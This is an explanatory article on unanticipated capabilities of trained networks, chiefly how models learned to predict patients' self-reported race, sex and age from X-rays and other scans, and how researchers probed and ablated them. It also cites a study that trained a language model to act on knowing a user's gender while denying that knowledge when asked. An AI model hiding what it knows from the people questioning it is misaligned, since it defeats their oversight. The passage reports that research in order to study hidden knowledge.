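# Unanticipated capabilities in trained models and how they were discovered

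## What is an unanticipated capability, and what counts as finding one?

An unanticipated capability is something a trained model can do that its developers neither aimed for nor predicted. The best-documented case is in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists had tacitly assumed was almost impossible. On datasets they had not been trained on, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

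Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, distinct from genetic ancestry, and they used patients' self-reported race. The result is odd partly because there is no obvious reason why a chest X-ray should contain information about such a category.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, usually start random. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The developers choose the examples, the labels and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not what the network learns as the error shrinks. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of such networks, "we specify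 how models learn, but not what they learn."

Unanticipated capabilities hardly matter for small models. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can do little except classify handwritten digits. Designers of large models, by contrast, often do not realise at first what their models can do, and they sometimes find out only after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, later named this the "unexpected capabilities problem", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that developers still often discover such abilities after deployment.

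### How training for one task leaves features for others

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) divides a network into two parts. The backbone is every layer except the last, and it turns an X-ray into a list of numbers called features. The prediction head is the last layer. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an answer, such as the probability that there is fluid around the lungs. In one of the paper's networks, the backbone produces 1,024 features, and the head uses the same features to compute 14 outputs, one for each diagnostic label.

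Features that have to serve 14 labels at once tend to describe the image in fairly general terms. The outline of the heart helps to detect an enlarged heart, and it also differs on average between men and women. The backbone learns only from the error on the diagnoses, so training does not penalise a feature for also carrying information about the patient's sex, as long as the head can weight that feature sensibly.

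*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different disciplines mean by "representation", describes an ideal from information theory in which a set of features contains everything the task requires and nothing else. Ordinary training rewards a model for learning what the task requires, but usually has no term that keeps out anything else.

Engineers routinely exploit the surplus through a form of transfer learning. They freeze the backbone, so that its weights no longer change, and replace the old head with a new one trained on different labels. The new labels may concern something that the people who trained the backbone never thought about.

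### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

A capability can be unintended but still anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a sedating allergy drug does not intend to make the patient drowsy, but expects it and has weighed it against the benefit. Similarly, developers who train a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, on large parts of the public web should not be surprised if it can write scam emails, even though they did not intend to build that ability.

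Prompting is an example of an ability that nobody predicted. Users of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could direct it to new tasks just by writing an instruction or a few examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that the smaller GPT-2 had shown barely any sign of this. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a general pattern in which specific capabilities can appear suddenly as developers make models larger. But OpenAI did want a more broadly able model, so whether an ability was "aimed for" depends on how specifically one describes the aim. A workable test is to check the record for whether the developers trained or tested for that particular ability, and whether anyone wrote down beforehand that it would appear.

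Whether a capability is unanticipated also depends on when the model was built. Anyone who has built a chest X-ray model since 2022 could have known that models can detect a patient's race from the images. If a new model turns out to have learned to do this, the capability is unintended but hard to call unanticipated.

Gichoya's team trained its networks on X-rays with race labels, so the networks were meant to predict race, and the surprise was how well they did it. The ability would be unanticipated in the full sense if it appeared in a network built only to diagnose disease. A high score from a network trained to classify race doesn't show whether that happens, and much of the later dispute is about the difference between these two cases.

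### What an AUC score means

AUC, which some papers write as AUROC, is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a classifier scores five X-rays. The two positives get 0.9 and 0.6, and the three negatives get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each positive with each negative gives six pairs. The positive at 0.9 outranks all three negatives, and the positive at 0.6 outranks all but the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

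The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five doesn't change it. Changing a clinic's cut-off doesn't affect it either, although the cut-off determines what happens to patients. With a cut-off of 0.5, this classifier catches both positives and raises one false alarm. At 0.65, it misses one positive and still raises the false alarm.

Researchers prefer AUC to accuracy when the groups differ in size. In the sample that Glocker and colleagues took from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, 78% of the scans come from patients who identify as White. A program that always answered "White" would be right on 78% of the scans, but its AUC would be 0.5, because it would give every patient the same score and every pair would tie. With more than two groups, researchers can compute a separate AUC for each group against all the others.

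### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone says that a chest X-ray model "knows" the patient's race. The sentence could mean any of the following:

- Race is *present in the data*. The images carry the information, so someone could train some model to extract it.
- Race is *encoded* in this model. Someone can read it from the features that this particular model computes.
- Race is *used* by this model. The information changes the model's outputs on its actual task.
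- Race is *elicitable* from this model. Someone can bring the model to report race with a stated amount of effort.

Only the claim about elicitation describes something the model can be made to do. The other claims describe where information is located and what it affects, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that data contain information about a property, it is enough to train a model to predict the property and get an AUC clearly above 0.5 on cases it has not seen, preferably from another hospital. This result does not show which features the model uses. If one hospital served mostly Black patients and stamped its films with a distinctive marker, a model could predict race well by detecting the marker. The hospital would then be a confounder, a third factor linked to both the image and the label. The images would still contain information about race, but the finding would be much less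 interesting.

We can't conclude anything from this about other models trained on the same images. A layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the image but cannot add any. If a backbone reduced each X-ray to its average brightness, the head would receive almost no other information about the picture. The form of the information also matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing before a simple weighted sum could pick it out.

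To show that a model encodes a property, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the model's frozen features. The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one may learn to compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues also advise comparing the probe's score with that of a probe trained on random features, because it is otherwise hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model's training.

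Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the backbone produces two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the diagnosis head adds them. Patient A has *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, while patient B has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Both sums are 4, so both patients get the same diagnosis. Suppose also that the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ tracks race. A probe that computes this difference gets 2 for A and −2 for B, so it can distinguish them by race even though race has no effect on the diagnosis.

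Glocker and colleagues make this argument with diagrams of coloured shapes. In one diagram, the same two features can be used to sort the items by colour or, with different weights, by shape, although neither property helps in sorting by the other. In another, colour and shape are so closely correlated that solving one task solves the other. A probe can succeed in both situations, so its success doesn't show which one holds. They conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that the information is used.

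Whether information is useful also depends on the task. Baker and colleagues distinguish between information being present, useful, readable and actually used, and give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls may be easy to read from the rat's brain activity but not help it find food. The texture becomes useful when the rat is looking for a good place to climb out.

Evidence that a model uses a piece of information has to come from intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. Ablation means removing or degrading part of an input or a model to see whether performance falls. A saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input to which the model's output is most sensitive, can suggest where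 to intervene.

The two-feature network shows how such a test works. If we replace both of a patient's features with their average, patients A and B both become (2, 2). This removes the difference between them but leaves the sum at 4. The diagnosis does not change, so the head was not using race. If the head had used only *x*₁, its output would have changed from 3 to 2 for patient A and from 1 to 2 for patient B, exposing the dependence.

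Barez and colleagues warn that if a real network's performance is unchanged after information is erased, this does not prove that the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Erasure can also damage neighbouring information, so a change in the output can wrongly suggest that the network was using the erased information.

A model can use information that direct questions don't reveal. The diagnostic network has 14 outputs, none of which is race, so nobody could ask it about race even if race affected all 14. A language model can answer questions, but its answers may be false. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to write replies consistent with knowing that the user is female, but to deny knowing this when asked directly.

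Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for prompting a model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) so that a test shows the best it can do. The evidence that a capability can be elicited is a successful performance together with a description of what was done to produce it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this description is really a claim about a testing configuration.

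It is harder to decide how much effort to allow in drawing out a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This seems too strict because it counts abilities that need fine-tuning as absent, when fine-tuning can either surface an ability the model already had or impart a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to distinguish those two cases mathematically.

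If there is no limit on training, "elicitable" means little more than "present in the data", because a large enough network can be taught almost anything its inputs contain. If a new head fitted to frozen features with a few hundred labelled X-rays can predict a patient's race, that is evidence that the backbone had already learned features related to race. If the whole network has to be retrained on a hundred thousand X-rays, the result is mostly evidence that X-rays contain information about race.

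## How was it found that models can read race, sex and age from medical images?

Between 2017 and 2021, several research teams trained networks to predict patients' age and sex from medical images. Researchers turned to race last, prompted by a separate audit which found that diagnostic networks missed illness more often in some groups of patients than in others.

### Age and sex from photographs of the eye

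Clinics photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to screen people with diabetes for damage. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues investigated whether such photographs could also help estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. They reused the training procedure of an earlier network that detected diabetic eye disease, but trained the new networks to predict the patient's age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure, body-mass index (BMI) and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

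The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 of them had joined UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69, and the rest had attended clinics that send photographs to EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The researchers tested the networks on other patients, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

There was no established benchmark, so the researchers compared each network's average error with the error from guessing the average value for every patient. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for. The HbA1c figures come from EyePACS and the others from UK Biobank.

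| Quantity | Network's average error | Error from guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| BMI | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups of patients, and the AUC for smoking was 0.71.

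Poplin and colleagues describe all of this information as "not previously thought to be present or quantifiable" in retinal images, but some of the results are much stronger than others. The networks could clearly predict age and sex, but their estimates of BMI were hardly better than guessing the average. Predicted systolic blood pressure rose with the true value up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the network tended to underestimate it in patients with the highest readings.

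The paper also reports, in a single sentence, an early result related to the finding about race: its approach could infer ethnicity. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 on UK Biobank and 0.75 on EyePACS. The 0.60 is less impressive than it sounds because about 90% of the UK Biobank patients were White. If the network assigned each label about as often as it occurred, it was right for roughly 93% of patients, while a program that always answered "White" would have been right for about 90%.

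The team also trained a network to predict directly who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, although the test set contained only 150 such events. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. A network that can estimate age to within about three years could come close to 0.70 using age alone, so the score doesn't show how much other information from the eye the network used.

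### Sex and age from chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, thought that diagnostic networks might fail at new hospitals because the networks had learned shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no valid link to the task. A patient's sex or age could serve as a shortcut only if a network could detect it, so the researchers tested whether networks could detect these traits. On X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital, their networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.96 and age with an AUC above 0.90. The networks identified BMI about as well as age, which surprised the researchers.

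Yi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology “forensics”*, repeated the exercise on a much larger collection, the 112,120 frontal chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released as ChestX-ray14. Their network for identifying sex had an AUC of 1.0 after rounding, and another network separated adults from children with an AUC of 0.99. On 662 X-rays from China, the AUCs were 0.98 for sex and 0.91 for separating adults from children, so the networks had not just learned features specific to one American hospital's X-rays.

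When Yi and colleagues trained and tested a network to identify sex using only children's X-rays, its AUC fell to 0.91. A drop would be expected if part of the visible difference between the sexes develops at puberty. The networks' ability to identify sex is also the least mysterious of their abilities, since radiologists can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray.

### How unequal errors raised the question of race

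The audit that pointed towards race is Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. The researchers trained networks to diagnose disease on three public collections of chest X-rays:

- MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, with 371,858 images of 65,079 patients
- CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, with 223,648 images of 64,740 patients
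- ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients

They also trained a network on all three together. The networks' AUCs, averaged over the diagnostic labels, were between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best at the time.

Besides the diseases, each network had an output for "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of them. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease label whom the network marked as "no finding". They chose this error because a hospital might use such a network to sort incoming X-rays by urgency. An ill patient marked as healthy would then go to the back of the queue, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label would still see a doctor.

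Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the network missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert. On ChestX-ray14, the rates were instead higher for men and for patients over 80, but the estimate for the over-80s may be unreliable because the test set was small.

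*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, a later study, measured such gaps in the same way. When its networks were trained only on real images, the underdiagnosis rates of the best- and worst-served groups by sex and race differed by 26 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR and 12 on CheXpert.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. The networks leaned towards labelling these patients "healthy". If they were simply worse at reading these patients' X-rays, they should also have marked more healthy people in those groups as ill.

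This is easy to explain for age. Networks can read age from a chest X-ray, and young patients are more often healthy. A network that can tell a patient is young will therefore tend to predict "no finding" more often, and miss more of the young people who are ill. The same explanation would work for race only if networks could also read race from the image, which was the only input they received in the audit.

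A network can have unequal error rates without recognising the groups, because a disease may be more common in one group or look different in it, or the labels may be less accurate for some patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the audit cannot separate bias in the networks from bias in the data. Recognition was still a possible explanation, and it was easy to test.

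Three of the audit's five authors joined the team that tested it. Their results first appeared in a preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, which investigates how image-based systems could produce the racial gaps found in earlier models. Banerjee and colleagues found little earlier work on recognising race in medical images, and suggest this is because radiologists don't normally know a patient's race or use it in diagnosis. One of the few earlier results was that a network built to grade arthritis from knee X-rays could not identify the patients' race.

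### Training networks to predict race

The published version is the Gichoya paper of 2022. For chest X-rays, the team used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, each with more than 220,000 images. They trained standard networks in the ordinary way to predict the patient's self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), then tested each network on new patients from the collection it was trained on and on the other two collections.

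They also trained networks to distinguish Black from White patients on mammograms, X-rays of the hand and neck, and CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. The table's figures for CT and mammograms combine all of a patient's images from one examination.

| Images | Training data | AUC on the same collection | AUC on outside collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Boston, Stanford or Emory | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
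| Chest CT | a national lung-screening trial, 512 patients | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | Emory, 997 patients | 0.91 | none |
| Hand X-ray | Digital Hand Atlas, 691 patients | 0.87 or 0.91 | none |
| Mammogram | Emory, 27,160 patients | 0.81 | none |

The outside tests matter most, because a network that had learned to recognise one hospital's markers or machines should do much worse elsewhere. For Black patients, the network trained in Boston scored 0.982 on new patients from Boston and 0.983 on patients from Emory. Its score for Asian patients, who made up under 4% of the people in either collection, fell from 0.986 to 0.914.

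These tests can't rule out a confounder that all three hospitals share, such as a disease more common in one group everywhere. Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible confounders, including body size and disease labels, and none came close to explaining the result. "We don't know how the machines are detecting race," Gichoya told Emory University (2022). Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of both the audit and the race paper, recalled in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that the results were confusing at first because nobody on the team could find a good proxy for race.

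The figures for images other than chest X-rays are less reliable. The paper gives the hand result as 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another. The mammogram score is 0.81 in the published paper, but the preprint gives it as 0.84 in one place and 0.91 in another. The published abstract also lists the mammogram score among results that held up on outside data, although the team trained and tested that network only on Emory patients. The top of the abstract's 0.91 to 0.99 range for X-rays is also slightly too high, since the highest score on an outside collection of chest X-rays was 0.983. These problems cast little doubt on the main result, which rests on three large collections and six tests across hospitals.

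The researchers trained new networks specifically to identify patients' race. The results show that the data contain information about race, but not that any product in use at a hospital had learned to detect it.

Banerjee and colleagues worried that networks learn to recognize race so easily that those trained for other purposes probably learn it too, and their preprint includes a first test of that idea. They added that human supervision would help little. If a network relied on race and misclassified Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images could not detect the pattern.

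### A conflicting result

Jabbour and colleagues had also tried to predict race in 2020 but got an AUC of only 0.66. Their sample was small, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.79, but even its upper end is well below the scores Gichoya's team obtained.

Gichoya and colleagues think the difference may come from the training method. They say the earlier group trained its networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only the final layers on its own patients' X-rays. They suggest that mismatched labels between the datasets may have lowered the score, but they could not check this because they had no access to those X-rays.

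If that account of the method is right, a simpler explanation is that the fixed layers could pass on only what they had learned to extract for their original task. The score of 0.66 would then partly measure how much information about race survived in those layers, so the X-rays could contain more. The small sample may also have mattered. It was large enough for the networks to learn to recognise sex almost perfectly, but the signal for race may be fainter and take more examples to learn.

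### What does the race label measure?

The label in these experiments is the patient's self-reported race, as recorded by the hospital. Gichoya and colleagues define race by the interaction between how others see a person and how that person identifies. They note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Self-reported race suits their purpose because they are studying discrimination, and people discriminate without knowing others' genetic information.

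The racial categories are coarse. The team left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. In the abstract of a 2023 *Science* perspective on the findings, James Zou and colleagues described race variables as "crude simplistic categories" (reproduced in Stanford Electrical Engineering's *James Zou discusses implications of the ability of AI*, 2023). In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), Zou pointed out that a person's race can depend on the country and the century. He also said there is no evidence that the models are detecting biological differences between the groups, and thought that features of the data, such as where and how each hospital takes its images, probably play a major role.

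So a high AUC shows that something in the images is correlated with the race that patients at these American hospitals report, not that race is a biological property. The correlation could come from anatomy, illness, living conditions, the handling of the X-ray or some mixture of these. The same network might do much worse in a country that classifies race differently, and the outside tests of the chest X-ray networks all used American hospitals.

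The high scores limit how many of the race labels could be wrong. Suppose a network predicted every patient's self-identified race correctly, but the hospital's records were wrong for 5% of the patients listed as Black and 5% of the others. Measured against those records, the network would have an AUC of only 0.95, because the AUC falls by the average of the two error rates. A real score of 0.98 therefore implies an average error rate of at most about 2%, provided that the errors are unrelated to what is in the images. Hospital records of race have a reputation for being unreliable, so these labels are more accurate than one might have expected.

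Zou also thinks the ability could be useful. Many medical records and studies lack information on race, which makes it hard to check whether different groups receive equally good care. A network that infers race from the images could supply this information accurately enough for an audit. It could perhaps also find finer groupings than "Asian", a label that covers people from both South and East Asia.

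### How well do radiologists do?

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether radiologists can identify race from images. They chose 480 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers from each sex, age and race group. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, labelled every X-ray with the patient's sex, age band and race. The radiologists worked independently, saw only the images, and did not know how many patients belonged to each group.

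The radiologists did fairly well on sex and much worse on age. On race they were only marginally better than chance.

Yang and colleagues used CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. A simple probe on its frozen features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, women with 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94. The AUC for race is far below the 0.98 of Gichoya's networks, but unlike CheXzero, those networks were trained to recognise race.

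The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists. The probe learned from labelled examples, while they had no practice or feedback. They also had to commit to one answer for each X-ray, which tends to lower an AUC because a person who can only answer "Black" or "White" can't indicate that they are less sure of some cases than others. The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists don't recognise race in their normal work, but it doesn't show whether they could learn to, for example from a few thousand labelled X-rays. Three radiologists is also a small sample, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

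### Other images and other attributes

Later work on age and sex has mostly confirmed the early results. In *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*, Ridley describes a study of more than 55,000 chest X-rays led by Jason Adleberg of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. One network predicted self-reported gender almost perfectly, and others predicted age group and ethnicity well.

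According to Healthcare in Europe, Yasuhito Mitsuyama, Daiju Ueda and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University trained a model in 2023 to estimate age from chest X-rays. They found that a gap between the estimate and the patient's real age was associated with chronic disease. If the association holds up, an inaccurate estimate may be more useful to a doctor than an accurate one, because the patient's age is already on file.

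Models have read race less accurately from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports an attempt to predict age, sex and race from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the beating heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race much less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well from one institution to another. The abstract in *Science* nevertheless lists cardiac ultrasound, along with chest X-rays, among the types of image from which models can infer race.

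The difference between the attributes makes anatomical sense, because hearts change visibly with age and differ between men and women, whereas the standard ultrasound measurements barely vary by race. The echocardiogram researchers concluded that their networks had predicted race indirectly, by detecting known confounders that are more common in some groups. The chest X-ray networks are harder to explain this way, because they lost little accuracy when tested on images from another hospital.

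## What in the images gives race away?

Researchers have searched for the signal in two ways. One is to try to predict race from a suspected confounder alone, such as body weight. If the confounder accounts for the network's ability, it should predict race about as well as the network does. The other is to remove part of the image, such as the bones or the fine detail, and test how well a network can still predict race. Gichoya and colleagues tried both and could not isolate any feature responsible. Later studies have found several features that explain part of the effect.

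### Predicting race from a confounder alone

Gichoya's team suspected that the images revealed race through traits that differ on average between racial groups in the United States. Black patients, for example, have higher average bone density and higher rates of some heart diseases. The researchers fitted simple statistical models to patients' records and measured how well the models predicted race.

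| Information given to the model | Collection | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Whether the hospital recorded a BMI at all | CheXpert | 0.52 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | up to 0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | up to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 |

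The networks that saw the images scored above 0.95 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, so none of these records comes close.

Many weak confounders could add up to a strong signal, but matching the networks would take more than 50 independent ones, each as informative as the disease labels. Suppose each confounder gives every patient a score, and the scores follow a bell curve within each racial group. If the two groups' averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.61 then corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, and an AUC of 0.98 to a *d* of about 2.9. Combining *n* independent confounders of equal strength multiplies *d* by √*n*, so raising *d* from 0.4 to 2.9 takes more than 50 of them. Real confounders overlap (heavier patients are more likely to have diabetes, for instance), so the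 actual number would be higher.

The researchers also held some confounders roughly constant. They divided the MIMIC-CXR patients into four weight bands and trained a network on each. The AUCs were between 0.89 and 0.98, even though weight is little help in distinguishing patients within a band. They also split the patients by age to test whether the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of poverty and discrimination on health, in which case race should be easier to detect in older patients. But the AUC for Black patients stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 in every age band and did not rise steadily with age.

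To test whether the network relied on signs of disease, the team trained and tested one only on X-rays labelled "no finding". Its AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as for a network trained on all the X-rays. The paper's summary table also lists an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which the main text doesn't discuss. Balancing the diseases usually means discarding many images, which might explain much of the drop, but the figure is low enough that disease may still play some part.

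These tests also have a general limit, because an image can record a confounder in much more detail than a patient's file does. BMI combines muscle and fat into a single number, but an X-ray shows how the tissue is distributed. The image also shows the heart's size and shape, where a label records only whether it is enlarged. The tests therefore rule out the recorded versions of these confounders more firmly than the confounders themselves.

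### Skewing the data on purpose

A network can predict race fairly well from a single confounder if the data are skewed enough. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* showed this with heart ultrasound videos by controlling the link between race and sex in the training sets. In the balanced set, half of the patients in each racial group were men, and the AUC for race was 0.57. In the most skewed set, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. As the skew approached this maximum, the AUC rose to about 0.84, which a network could achieve by recognising sex.

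The team also predicted race from the patients' other illnesses alone and got an AUC of 0.62, about the same as the network trained on videos from the same hospital. Known confounders are therefore enough to explain the result for heart ultrasound. For chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.65 from other illnesses and more than 0.95 from the images, so known confounders leave most of the ability unexplained.

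Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, applied the idea to chest X-rays, but skewed the test set rather than the training set. They tested a network trained on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients, using images from MIMIC-CXR. At one extreme, all the White patients in the test set were men and all the non-White patients were women, and at the other extreme it was the reverse. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 between the two extremes. When the researchers skewed age in the same way, it fell to 0.85.

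They conclude that confounders may be the main route by which networks predict race from chest X-rays, but their numbers suggest a weaker effect. A network that recognised only sex would have ranked nearly every pair of patients correctly at one end of the scale and nearly every pair wrongly at the other, so its AUC would have changed by almost 1. The actual drop of 0.06 means that sex influences the prediction but contributes little of the accuracy.

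### Removing parts of the image

How to interpret an ablation depends on whether the researchers retrain the network. If they train a new network on the altered images and it scores well, those images must still contain information about race. If they alter only the test images, a low score may mean that the alteration removed the information, or that the network performs poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. Gichoya's team retrained its networks for the tests of frequency, resolution, bone and patches, but not for those of noise, blur and lungs.

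**Frequency.** A frequency filter separates the broad shapes in an image from the fine detail. For example, a row of four pixels with brightnesses 2, 4, 8 and 10 is the sum of a coarse pattern (3, 3, 9, 9) and a fine one (−1, 1, −1, 1). A low-pass filter keeps the coarse pattern, which looks like a blurred version of the original, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine one, which consists of edges and texture.

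Real filters use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. It produces a map of how strong each pattern is, with the broadest stripes at the centre and the finest at the edge. In their preprint, Banerjee and colleagues describe setting everything outside a central circle to zero for a low-pass filter, and everything inside it to zero for a high-pass filter. They then reversed the transform to get an image back, and trained networks on the filtered images.

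With low-pass filtering, the networks predicted race well until the circle's diameter shrank to about 10, when the images were very blurred. With high-pass filtering, they predicted it well up to a diameter of about 100. By then, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

The researchers also kept only the frequencies in a ring between two circles. For distinguishing White patients from everyone else, the AUC was 0.86 for the ring between diameters 10 and 25, 0.84 between 100 and 125, and 0.75 between 125 and 150. When they instead deleted everything between 10 and 150, the AUC was 0.82. So no single range of frequencies is necessary, and several are enough to predict race fairly well.

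The networks may have predicted race from the high-pass-filtered images using ordinary anatomy that people could no longer see. The outlines of the ribs, heart and shoulders are edges, and a high-pass filter preserves edges even when the picture has too little contrast for a person to make them out.

**Resolution.** The team shrank the MIMIC-CXR images to various sizes and trained a network on each. These are the preprint's AUCs for Black patients:

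| Image size in pixels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.68 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.72 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.79 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.96 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.98 |

A model can predict race from a 4 × 4 image, which has only sixteen brightness values, but its AUC of 0.63 is slightly below the 0.65 that Gichoya's team got from age, sex, disease and body size. Those sixteen values could easily reflect a patient's size and position, so the model may not be using whatever raises the AUC to 0.98 at full resolution.

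The researchers added noise or blur to the test images only. On the original images, the AUC for each group was 0.93 or 0.94. According to the text of both versions of the paper, it fell to 0.74–0.80 with noise and 0.64–0.72 with blur. The preprint's table gives lower figures, 0.64–0.72 with noise and 0.59–0.64 with blur.

Blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, and networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blur was severe. Much of the drop in the blur test may therefore have occurred because the network wasn't trained on blurred images, rather than because blurring removed information.

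**Bone.** Bone shows up bright on an X-ray, so the team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum to remove differences in bone density, then retrained the model. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.94 on CheXpert. Bone density is therefore not essential, though Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone remained visible. Capping brightness also does little to hide the shape and spacing of the ribs.

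**Lungs.** The researchers used software to separate the lungs from the rest of the image, then took a network trained on whole X-rays and tested it on each part. The AUCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on the lungs alone and 0.85 to 0.87 on everything else. This suggests that more of the signal lies outside the lungs, but the network had not been trained on images cut up this way, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports a related test on diagnostic networks, in which masking or cropping to the lungs made race harder to read on another hospital's images but had little effect on the original hospital's.

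**Patches.** The team also divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. Blanking out any one square and retraining left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. This makes it unlikely that the networks depended on something like a marker in one corner of the film. The researchers then did the opposite, enlarging a single square to full size and training a network on that alone:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
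|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

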